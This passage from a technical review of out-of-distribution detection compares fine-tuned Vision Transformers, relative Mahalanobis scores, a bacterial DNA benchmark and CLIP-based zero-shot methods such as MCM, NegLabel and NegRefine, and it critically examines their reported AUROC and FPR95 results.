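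$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of CIFAR-10 images clicked}+\text{share of CIFAR-100 images left}\big)$$

So the researchers sorted about 96% of images correctly. At the threshold above, the model's average accuracy is (95.0 + 81.3)/2, or about 88%, which means it makes about three times as many errors as the researchers even though the AUROCs match.

### How much of the gain is due to pretraining

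The new detector differed from the previous best one in architecture, pretraining data and score, and any of these differences could have produced the gain. Fort and colleagues varied some of them. Every model in the next table was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10. All were pretrained on ImageNet-21k with supervision except DINO, which was pretrained without labels.

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) | AUROC, MSP (%) |
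|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet, smaller | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT ResNet, larger | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| DINO ViT | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| ViT | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT with ResNet-50 front end | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| ViT-L | 94.7 | 98.0 | 94.3 |

BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of pretrained ResNets. The smaller model was pretrained on the same data as the ViT but scored below the earlier record, so large-scale pretraining is not enough by itself. The larger model beat the record but scored more than five points below the standard ViT, even though it classified CIFAR-100 slightly better.

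MLP-Mixer came within a fraction of a point of the ViT without using attention, the operation that defines a transformer. This suggests that strong detection doesn't require a transformer. Fort and colleagues take the result as evidence that pretraining helps some architectures more than others. But the table has no results for these architectures without pretraining, so we can't tell whether the better ones gain more from pretraining or would be better anyway.

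The DINO comparison tests whether labels matter in pretraining, since DINO is pretrained without them. DINO was less accurate than the ViT after fine-tuning, and detection improved with accuracy during fine-tuning, so the researchers stopped fine-tuning one ViT early, at about DINO's accuracy. That ViT scored 93.1% on detection, compared with 88.8% for DINO. Supervised pretraining therefore seems to add about four points here, although the two training methods differ in more than the use of labels. DINO still beat the old record with the Mahalanobis distance, but not with MSP.

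Fort and colleagues didn't test a transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) published a similar detector a month later in *OODformer*. They didn't train a transformer from scratch either, because they considered large-scale pretraining a precondition for using transformers. They did test ResNets with and without pretraining. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, a ResNet-50 scored 87.5% from scratch and 89.9% after ImageNet pretraining. Part of that small gain may have come from enlarging the images sevenfold, which they did only for the pretrained networks.

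The small transformer DeiT-Tiny, pretrained on ImageNet rather than the larger ImageNet-21k, scored 94.4% on the same test. Its classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.4%, the same as that of the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so neither higher accuracy nor a bigger pretraining set explains its lead over the ResNets. This result fits the ablations by Fort and colleagues, in which ResNets gained little from pretraining and pretrained transformers did far better, for reasons the experiments only partly explain.

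### The same score on untrained, frozen and fine-tuned features

The comparison between 85.6% and 96.2% also mixes two scoring methods. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) applied the same scores to a Wide ResNet trained from scratch and to pretrained models. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar, the Mahalanobis distance gave 74.9% on the Wide ResNet and 94.4% on a fine-tuned ViT. On the pretrained ViT before fine-tuning it gave 67.2%, which was worse than on the Wide ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100.

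Their explanation relies on the Mahalanobis distance being a sum over directions in feature space. In the Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 images were noticeably farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions still added a lot to the total and obscured the difference. Podolskiy and colleagues found the opposite for fine-tuned RoBERTa, where the low-variance directions revealed unfamiliar requests.

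The fix is to subtract the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the familiar data, ignoring classes. If $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ and $d_0(x)$ the distance to that overall Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis score is

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x)=-\min_c\big(d_c(x)-d_0(x)\big)$$

In a direction where all classes have the same distribution, the two terms of the relative distance are nearly equal and cancel. Ren and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 1,024 dimensions, only the first of which distinguished familiar from unfamiliar points. The ordinary distance scored 83% and the relative distance scored 100%.

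On real images, the relative score raised the frozen ViT's result from 67.2% to 79.9% and the Wide ResNet's from 74.9% to 81.0%. It lowered the fine-tuned ViT's slightly, from 94.4% to 93.1%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. With or without the relative score, the frozen ViT did no better than the Wide ResNet, which was trained from scratch. The large gain in these experiments therefore needed both pretraining and fine-tuning, though later frozen models do much better.

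### A transformer control on ImageNet

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, came closer to the missing control, though they used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data instead of CIFAR-100. They collected 296 ViTs, some trained only on those 1,000 classes and others first trained on ImageNet-21k or with CLIP's image-caption method. The near-OOD test was NINCO, a set of photographs that its creators checked by hand to remove any images of ImageNet classes.

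ImageNet-21k pretraining gave the best detectors. With the Mahalanobis distance, the best of these models had a false positive rate below 30% on NINCO, while every model trained only on the 1,000 classes stayed above about 40% with any score. This is good evidence that broader pretraining improves a transformer's detection of near shifts. With the maximum logit, a score that takes the classifier's largest raw output, errors on NINCO mostly followed the model's accuracy, whatever its pretraining, and the additional benefit of ImageNet-21k appeared in the features.

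The same experiments showed that this benefit can be fragile. Müller and Hein also tested synthetic images, such as noise, which any detector should reject. One ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a false positive rate of 0% on these images after fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01, but 48% with a rate of 0.03. Its accuracy (84.5% and 83.9%) and its result on NINCO (32% and 34%) barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and near shifts would not have noticed the problem. The maximum logit rejected almost all the synthetic images in both cases.

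Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the Mahalanobis distance's inconsistency to the length of the feature vectors. The distance assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, and large variations in length break that assumption. Scaling each vector to length one before fitting the means and covariance, as the nearest-neighbour detector already does, improved results consistently across 44 models with different architectures and pretraining. The ResNets that did badly in the 2021 studies were tested without this correction, so some of the differences between backbones in those studies may reflect a poor match between features and score.

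### A few known outliers

A developer sometimes has a few examples of the inputs a system should reject. Fort and colleagues tested how much these help, a setting they call few-shot outlier exposure. They took the features of the ViT with the ResNet-50 front end and trained a linear classifier on 110 classes: the 100 familiar ones from CIFAR-100 and the ten unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10. The score is the total probability that this classifier gives to the familiar classes:

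$$S_{\text{OE}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{100}p(c\mid x)$$

With one example per unfamiliar class, the training data contain 50,000 familiar images and only ten outliers. The method repeats each outlier 500 times so that every class has 500 entries.

| CIFAR-10 examples per class | AUROC without fine-tuning (%) | AUROC after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 92.9 | 99.0 |
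| 10 | 95.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 99.7 |

Ten outlier images in total raised the fine-tuned model's score from 96.2% to 98.7%. Without fine-tuning, even 1,000 images left the model below that level. According to the researchers, fine-tuning gathers each class into a tight cluster, including classes the model hasn't trained on, so one example is enough to locate the cluster. The outliers' class labels also mattered less after fine-tuning, and treating all the outliers as one extra class worked almost as well as using the labels.

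These figures are for an easier task than the earlier ones, because the training outliers come from the same ten classes as the test outliers. The method suits a system whose operators keep meeting the same kind of unwanted input and can add examples as they find them. The experiment doesn't measure whether a few pictures of trucks and frogs would help the detector reject outliers from other classes. Fort and colleagues also gave CLIP only the names of the unfamiliar classes, which is weaker help than example images.

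### Bacterial DNA

Fort and colleagues applied the same method to DNA sequences, using a benchmark from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). Ren, Liu and colleagues built that benchmark because a program that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments can only name the ones in its training data, and they cite estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria nobody has yet described.

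The DNA dataset splits classes of bacteria by date of discovery. Ten classes known before 2011 are the familiar data, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are used for validation, and another 60 discovered after 2016 are the unfamiliar test data. Each input is a string of 250 letters, each of them A, C, G or T. This is a near shift because the new and old classes are close to each other on the evolutionary tree.

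Fort and colleagues pretrained a small BERT-style transformer on such strings by hiding 15% of the letters and having the model predict them. It predicted 48% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then fine-tuned it to classify the ten familiar classes and compared it with a convolutional network trained from scratch.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) | AUROC, MSP (%) |
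|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 85.9 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.8 | 77.5 | 73.5 |

The transformer was pretrained on the task's own training sequences and unlabelled validation data, not on a large, general collection of DNA, so the improvement is not evidence about large-scale pretraining. The validation data include sequences from the 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the transformer was also pretrained on unfamiliar bacteria, though not on those in the test. The experiment compares this transformer with a convolutional network that did not have the extra unlabelled training, and again it includes no transformer without pretraining.

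The Mahalanobis figure also depends on when training stops. Fort and colleagues used the validation data, including its unfamiliar classes, to choose the best version of the model for each score. In Ren and colleagues' 2021 paper, the transformer's Mahalanobis AUROC peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning, when its accuracy was only 84%, and had dropped to 55.9% by the end. The convolutional network's fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. At the end of training, the transformer led by under three points with the Mahalanobis score, 5.5 points with MSP (72.0% against 66.5%), and three points with the relative Mahalanobis score.

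Nor was 66% really the best earlier result, as Fort and colleagues describe it. In 2019, Ren and colleagues had already reached 75.5% without pretraining, by using a language model for DNA instead of a classifier. Their first attempt, which scored each sequence by how probable the model found it, managed only 62.6%. The probability depended heavily on the share of G and C letters in a sequence, a background property that says little about whether its class is new. They therefore trained a second model on sequences with random letter changes, which destroy the informative patterns but keep the background, and took the ratio of the two probabilities:

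$$S_{\text{LLR}}(x)=\log\frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. Against the detector that compares these two models, the transformer's advantage shrinks from about 11 points to two. The later relative Mahalanobis score uses the same idea.

Even at its best, the transformer detects new bacteria poorly. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of sequences from new classes, it also wrongly flags 68% of sequences from familiar classes. A few known outliers help here too. One example from each of the 60 test classes raised the fine-tuned model's AUROC from about 77% to between 82% and 84%, and 100 examples per class raised it to 88%.

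## Image-text models: detecting unfamiliar images from class names alone

Most of the image detectors in the previous section needed pictures of the familiar classes to train a classifier or fit a distance. With CLIP, a developer can use a list of class names instead.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one feature space. To build a classifier, the developer puts each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" and encodes the phrases once. For an image $x$ and the phrase $t_i$ for class $i$, the similarity is

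$$s_i(x)=\frac{\mathcal I(x)\cdot\mathcal T(t_i)}{\lVert \mathcal I(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mathcal T(t_i)\rVert}$$

where $\mathcal I$ and $\mathcal T$ are the two encoders. The classifier picks the class with the highest similarity. Some class always comes top, so a detector has to judge from the same similarities whether the top match is a good one.

### When the unfamiliar names are known

Fort and colleagues tested CLIP with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. With only the 100 familiar class names, the AUROC was 69.5%. They then added the ten CIFAR-10 names, applied softmax to the image's similarities to all 110 names, and used the total probability of the familiar names as the score. The AUROC rose to 94.7%, close to the 96.2% of their fine-tuned Vision Transformer, which had trained on 50,000 CIFAR-100 images but had no information about the unfamiliar data.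 When the unfamiliar images were street numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the familiar names alone gave an AUROC of 89.2%, and both lists together again gave 94.7%. The two-list results match because exchanging the lists turns each score $p$ into $1-p$, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. The test therefore measures how well CLIP sorts pictures between two known lists, which is easier than detecting that a picture belongs on no list.

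Researchers disagree about whether this counts as zero-shot detection. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines zero-shot as using no images of the familiar classes in training or inference, and credits Fort and colleagues with the first such method. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) leaves the method out of its comparisons because a deployed system would not have the unfamiliar names. If zero-shot detection means working from the familiar names alone, only the results obtained without the unfamiliar names qualify, such as the 69.5% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

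### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a score that uses only the $K$ familiar names. Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) is the maximum softmax probability with CLIP's similarities in place of a classifier's logits:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

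The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between similarities, and a lower temperature exaggerates them more. Ming and colleagues use $\tau=1$. CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so at that temperature every score is only slightly above $1/K$. For a moderate or high temperature, a first-order expansion gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac1K\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}(x)-\bar s(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

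where $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity and $\bar s$ the average. MCM then ranks images by how far the best match stands above the average match. The ranking barely depends on $\tau$, which fits the paper's finding that temperatures from 0.5 to 100 perform about equally well. The highest similarity on its own lacks this correction, so an image that is moderately similar to every phrase can look familiar.

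The paper's theorem compares MCM with the highest similarity alone. Write $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$ for an image's highest and second-highest similarities. The theorem assumes that an unfamiliar image is about equally similar to all the names except possibly the top one. Formally, some $\delta>0$ exists such that, with probability 1 over unfamiliar images,

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq(1)}\big(s_{(2)}(x)-s_i(x)\big)<\delta$$

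Let $\lambda$ be the threshold for MCM and $\lambda_0$ the threshold for the highest similarity, each normally set to accept 95% of familiar images. The theorem states that MCM's false positive rate is no higher than that of the highest similarity for any temperature above

$$T=\frac{\lambda(K-1)\,(\lambda_0+\delta-s_{(2)})}{K\lambda-1}$$

The proof starts from the condition under which MCM wrongly accepts an unfamiliar image, $\sum_i e^{(s_i-s_{(1)})/\tau}<1/\lambda$. Because $e^u\ge 1+u$, this condition requires $\sum_i(s_{(1)}-s_i)>(K-1/\lambda)\tau$. The assumption limits how much of that sum can come from differences among the lower similarities, so $s_{(1)}$ must exceed $s_{(2)}-\delta+(K-1/\lambda)\tau/(K-1)$. When $\tau>T$, that bound is above $\lambda_0$, so the highest-similarity detector also accepts the image.

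Ming and colleagues checked the condition on 100 ImageNet classes, with plant photographs from iNaturalist as the unfamiliar data. They estimated $\lambda_0\approx0.26$, $\delta\approx0.03$, $s_{(2)}\approx0.23$ and $\lambda\approx0.011$, which gives $T\approx0.65$, below their temperature of 1. The result is sensitive to $\lambda$ because $K\lambda$ is barely above 1. If $\lambda$ were 0.0105, $T$ would be about 1.25 and the guarantee would not apply. The check also uses one typical value for the second-highest similarity, which varies from image to image.

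The experiments are stronger evidence for the softmax than the theorem is. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the softmax lowered the average FPR95 across four unfamiliar datasets from 69.1% to 42.7%.

### A worked example of temperature

Suppose a task has three familiar class names. A familiar image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to these names, and an unfamiliar image has similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. At a temperature of 1, the familiar image has an MCM score of 0.358 and the unfamiliar image has 0.337. At a temperature of 0.01, the scores are about 1.00 and 0.67.

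AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Both temperatures put this pair in the right order, so the wider gap at the lower temperature doesn't improve either metric. Three more invented images show how temperature can change the order.

| Image | Similarities | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one name fits | 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.358 | 1.00 |
| Familiar, two names fit equally | 0.30, 0.30, 0.18 | 0.346 | 0.50 |
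| Familiar, all names fit fairly well | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar, equally far from all names | 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.337 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar, very far from one name | 0.22, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.347 | 0.88 |

The low temperature gives a poor score to an image that fits two familiar names, such as a husky when the list also contains "malamute". The high temperature gives a poor score to an image that fits all the names fairly well, because its best match is close to its average match. Each temperature ranks four of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs correctly, so these images give no reason to prefer either.

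Only a test on many images can settle the choice, and the result applies only to the score and list of names tested. As the temperature approaches zero, MCM ranks images by the gap between their top two similarities. Ming and colleagues tested a score based on that gap alone on ImageNet, where its average AUROC was 70.2%, compared with 90.8% for MCM at a temperature of 1.

### ImageNet results for far and near shifts

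Two later papers ran MCM on harder tests. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and ten others as the unfamiliar. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) used NINCO, the hand-checked set of photographs that contain no ImageNet classes. All the results in the table use the same base-sized CLIP model.

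| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | iNaturalist (plants) | 94.6 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SUN (scenes) | 92.6 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Places (scenes) | 89.8 | 44.7 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Textures | 86.1 | 57.8 |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 20 similar classes | 98.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 10 similar classes | 98.1 | 12.9 |
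| 100 ImageNet classes | 10 other classes | 87.2 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | NINCO | 74.3 | 79.3 |

The test with ten familiar classes is a near shift because the unfamiliar classes are close in meaning to the familiar ones, as wolves are to dogs, yet its results are better than those on the far datasets. The number of class names probably matters here, since an unfamiliar image is less likely to match one of ten names than one of 1,000. On the four far datasets, the average FPR95 was 0.3% with ten familiar classes, 2.6% with 20 and 32.6% with 100. On NINCO, which has both a long list of names and a near shift, MCM accepts nearly 80% of unfamiliar images, while the best fine-tuned Vision Transformers in Müller and Hein's collection accepted fewer than 30%.

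A baseline that needed training beat MCM in Ming and colleagues' experiments, although they present MCM as better than such methods. They trained a linear probe on the frozen image features of a larger CLIP model and scored images by energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the probe's logits. On the far datasets, this gave an AUROC of 93.5%, against 91.5% for MCM on the same model. Scoring images by the probe's maximum softmax probability instead gave only 85.7%.

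They also compared class prototypes built from names with prototypes built from images. On the four far datasets, MCM averaged 90.8%, while a Mahalanobis distance fitted to CLIP's image features averaged 73.1%. The comparison probably understates what the image features can do, because they did not scale the feature vectors to length one. Müller and Hein later found that this scaling consistently improved the Mahalanobis distance. In a test with bird photographs as the familiar data and similar backgrounds without birds as the unfamiliar data, the Mahalanobis distance did better than MCM, at 99.6% against 98.4%.

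### Generating candidate names for each image

MCM compares an image only with the names of familiar classes. ZOC, a method by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, also generates words for what else the image might show. They trained a text decoder on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, to describe an image from CLIP's features. At each position in the description, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words. It adds these words to the familiar names, applies softmax and uses the total probability of the added words as evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

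ZOC can detect an unfamiliar image even when the words it generates don't include the right name. In one example, the familiar classes included airplanes, cars, birds and cats, and the image showed a boat. The generated words did not include "boat", but some of them fitted the image better than any familiar name did. With 20 CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and the other 80 as unfamiliar, ZOC reached an AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 78.1% for CLIP's maximum softmax probability. Over five such tests, ZOC averaged 91.0% and maximum softmax probability averaged 87.3%.

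The same mechanism also produces false alarms, because the decoder describes familiar images too. For a picture of an espresso, a familiar class, it generated "coffee", and the detector flagged the image as unfamiliar. The problem gets worse with detailed class lists. Jiang and colleagues built a stronger version for ImageNet, in which one model described each image and ChatGPT removed words that resembled the familiar names. It averaged 81.8% on the four far datasets, nine points below MCM.

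ZOC receives no list of unfamiliar classes, so in that sense it is zero-shot even when it generates the right name for one. The decoder's training on captioned COCO photographs is a stronger reason to doubt that ZOC is zero-shot. COCO's everyday objects probably include many CIFAR classes, so the decoder may have trained on pictures of both familiar and unfamiliar classes. Ming and colleagues point out that COCO does not cover ImageNet's categories in the same way, which would help explain why ZOC does well on CIFAR and badly on ImageNet.

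### Ten thousand negative labels

Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, uses one fixed list of extra words for every image. The words come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For each noun and adjective, the method measures its distance from the familiar names that are closest to it in meaning, then keeps the 10,000 words with the greatest distance. With $K$ familiar names and $M$ negative words, whose similarities to the image are $\tilde s_j$, the score is

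$$S_{\text{neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=0.01$. The method splits the negative words into 100 groups, computes the score with each group and averages the results, so that an accidental match affects only one group.

In the worked example, the unfamiliar image had similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. If one negative word has a similarity of 0.28 to it, its score drops to about 0.001. The husky, which has a similarity of 0.30 to two familiar names, keeps a score close to 1 if its best negative word is at 0.20, because the formula adds the familiar names' contributions instead of making them compete. The sum also makes the score more robust to changes of style. With sketches of the ImageNet classes as the familiar data, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 93.6%, compared with 82.3% for MCM.

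Jiang and colleagues explain why a longer list of negative words helps by treating each word as a yes-or-no test. Suppose a word matches a familiar image with probability 0.02 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.04. With 100 independent words, the expected numbers of matches are 2 and 4, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.0, so the two groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 words, the expected numbers are 200 and 400, with standard deviations of 14 and 20, so the groups barely overlap. In general, the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, grows in proportion to $\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of words.

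Real words are neither independent nor equally informative, and on ImageNet the average AUROC peaks at 94.2% with 10,000 words and falls to 92.7% with 50,000. Choosing words by their distance from the familiar names also works poorly for short lists. The 100 most distant words gave an AUROC of 53.2%, barely above guessing, because they were far from the unfamiliar images as well. By comparison, 100 random words gave 90.3% and 10,000 random words gave 92.0%, so most of the benefit comes from covering a wide range of meanings.

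NegLabel's AUROC is 94.2%, compared with 90.8% for MCM, and its average FPR95 is 25.4%, compared with 43.9%. Part of that gain comes from the phrase around each name. NegLabel puts "The nice" before each name, and this phrase did best of the eight the researchers compared on the same four unfamiliar datasets. With "A photo of a", which is close to MCM's phrase, NegLabel's AUROC is 91.3% and its FPR95 is 36.8%.

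A list of 10,000 words may well contain the names of the test classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so when one group of ImageNet classes is tested against another, the candidate words include the unfamiliar names. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the source of words is large enough, and compare it to testing CLIP itself, which may have processed relevant images in pretraining. Their argument is a reasonable defense of the method, since the selection rule uses only the familiar names. It remains unclear how well the results carry over to unfamiliar inputs whose names aren't on the list.

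NegLabel's advantage depends on having suitable words, and the best available evidence for this comes from changing the word list. With English Wikipedia titles instead of WordNet, the average AUROC dropped to 88.2%, below MCM's, and AUROC on Textures dropped from 90.2% to 73.4%. A different list of English words gave an average of 92.8%. A list can suit the test without having been built for it. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the actual names of the unfamiliar classes, as Fort and colleagues had done, the average reached 96.9% and FPR95 fell to 14.7%. This suggests that a general word list can be improved on, but it no longer tests detection from familiar names alone.

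### Harder tests and better word lists

The four far datasets are unreliable tests. Ansari and colleagues found ImageNet classes in 26% of the SUN images they sampled, and they cite an earlier check that put the figure for Places at 60%. They therefore compared the methods on cleaner data.

| Method | iNaturalist AUROC (%) | NINCO AUROC (%) | NINCO FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 79.5 | 68.0 | 78.7 |
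| MCM | 94.6 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| NegLabel | 99.5 | 77.3 | 68.7 |
| CSP | 99.6 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| NegRefine | 99.6 | 81.9 | 62.0 |

CSP, a 2024 extension of NegLabel, adds phrases made of an adjective and a general noun. The methods that use negative labels have almost solved detection of iNaturalist's plants, but they still accept more than 60% of unfamiliar images on NINCO.

Many of the remaining errors come from negative words that fit familiar images. For example, WordNet contains "African daisy", and CLIP matches a photograph of a daisy more strongly to that than to "daisy". A beach photograph matches "Costa Rica" better than "beach". NegRefine uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subcategories of the familiar names, which make up about a quarter of the list of negative words.

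Other images really do show two things, such as a bee on a flower called a tickseed sunflower. Here the negative word is correct and so is the familiar one. NegRefine joins the two into a phrase and checks whether the phrase fits better than the negative word alone:

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{s(x,\;y_i\text{ and }n_j)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\;y_i\text{ and }n_j)/\tau}+e^{s(x,\;n_j)/\tau}}$$

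Here $y_i$ and $n_j$ range over the five best familiar names and the five best negative words. For the bee, the similarity rises from 0.319 for "tickseed sunflower" to 0.344 for "bee and tickseed sunflower". At a temperature of 0.01, this gives a value of 0.92. The method adds twice this value to the NegLabel score.

NegRefine still uses only the names of the familiar classes, and its 81.9% on NINCO is the best result among such methods in this comparison. On another near shift, with 99 ImageNet classes as familiar and ten as unfamiliar, it reached an AUROC of 91.7% and an FPR95 of 41.0%, compared with 89.5% and 52.9% for NegLabel.

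### Choosing words with the help of images

The largest recent gain on near shifts comes from a method that uses more than class names. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, argue that NegLabel measures the wrong distance when it selects words. CLIP's pretraining aligns images with text, so a word can be far from every familiar name and still lie close to familiar images. In their example, "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, matched a picture of a triceratops better than "triceratops" did.

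Their method, InterNeg, averages the features of some training images from each familiar class to get a prototype $p_i$. With $e_i$ as the text features of the class name and $e_w$ those of a candidate word, it keeps the word only if

$$1-\cos(e_w,p_i)>1-\cos(e_i,p_i)\quad\text{for every class } i$$

so the word must fit each class's images less well than the class's own name does. During testing, InterNeg also converts images that score as clearly unfamiliar into extra text vectors and adds those that pass the same check to its negative list.

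Xu and colleagues report that InterNeg raises AUROC by 5.5 points over earlier methods on a near-shift benchmark and lowers FPR95 by 2.1 points. On the usual far datasets, it raises AUROC by 0.8 points and lowers FPR95 by 3.5. They say InterNeg needs no training on any data, which is true in the sense that CLIP's weights do not change. But it uses labelled images of the familiar classes, so it falls outside the survey's definition of zero-shot. Jiang and colleagues had considered choosing words by their distance from familiar images and ruled it out for this reason.

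A separate problem is that the extra vectors come from the test images. By the end of a test, the detector has adapted to the kind of unfamiliar image it was meant to find without such help, and its results may depend on how many of these images arrive and how early. The 5.5 points therefore reflect both a better selection rule and information that NegLabel and NegRefine do not use.

Like InterNeg, *TINS* (2026) samples training images to choose its words, while *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps NegLabel's setting, with no training on familiar samples.

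### Open-vocabulary object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Conventional detectors have a fixed set of classes, but open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO accept a list of class names as text when they run. (Grounding DINO is not one of the self-supervised DINO models.) A developer can add a class by typing its name, but an object whose class is not listed may still receive the closest listed name, as in CLIP classification.

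*NegAS* (2026) brings negative labels to this setting. A language model receives the familiar names and writes candidate negative labels. The method keeps the candidates whose lowest similarity to any familiar name is smallest. This rule is looser than NegLabel's, which uses similarity to the closest familiar names. If the familiar names are "dog" and "truck", "wolf" can qualify because it is far from "truck", which is useful for near shifts, but "poodle" can also qualify, even though a poodle is a dog.

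The method is zero-shot as long as the language model receives only the names of the familiar classes, even if some of its suggestions match the test classes. It would no longer be zero-shot if a developer wrote the prompt with the test classes in mind, because the suggestions could then reveal information about the outliers. The detector may also have already encountered the objects that a test treats as unfamiliar, because its grounded pretraining links phrases to regions of images.

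## Comparisons across model sizes

Pretrained models usually come in several sizes, so a developer who wants a better detector can try a larger model. Researchers measure the gain by running the same detection method on checkpoints (released sets of weights) of different sizes from one model family.

### Fine-tuned image models, 2022 and 2023

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) pretrained Vision Transformers of three sizes on JFT, Google's in-house collection of up to 4 billion labelled web images. They fine-tuned each model on the task and used maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. All three models had the same additions for estimating uncertainty, including a low-compute form of ensembling. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

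| Familiar against unfamiliar | Small (22 million parameters) | Base (87 million) | Large (325 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 against street numbers | 88.2 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against street numbers | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet against Places365 | 77.3 | 80.1 | 83.1 |

Each increase in size improved every result, and the hardest CIFAR test gained the most.

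A year later, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) repeated the ImageNet test with a model nearly 70 times as large as the large one above. It scored 88%, against 83% for a plain large Vision Transformer. Besides being larger, the new model divides images into patches 14 pixels wide instead of 32, which preserves more detail. Many Places images also show ImageNet objects, which limits the score any detector can reach on this test. Plex's additions lowered the 22-billion-parameter model's score to 86%, perhaps because the cost of pretraining forced the researchers to add them only during fine-tuning.

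MSP depends on a classifier, and larger models classify better, so these gains may come from the classifier as much as from the features. Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between detection AUROC and predictive performance. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, 2023) also reports a positive correlation between accuracy and detection across 525 ImageNet classifiers. Distillation consistently improved detection in that study, but it hurt MSP in the earlier tests of text classifiers.

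### Two detectors without a classifier

Barkley and colleagues removed the classifier. They kept every backbone frozen, gave the detectors only unlabelled familiar data, and tested 59 backbone-task pairs, 51 for images and eight for text. They ran two very different detectors on the same features to check whether any benefit of model size depends on the detector.

One detector is the label-free Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of all the familiar data.

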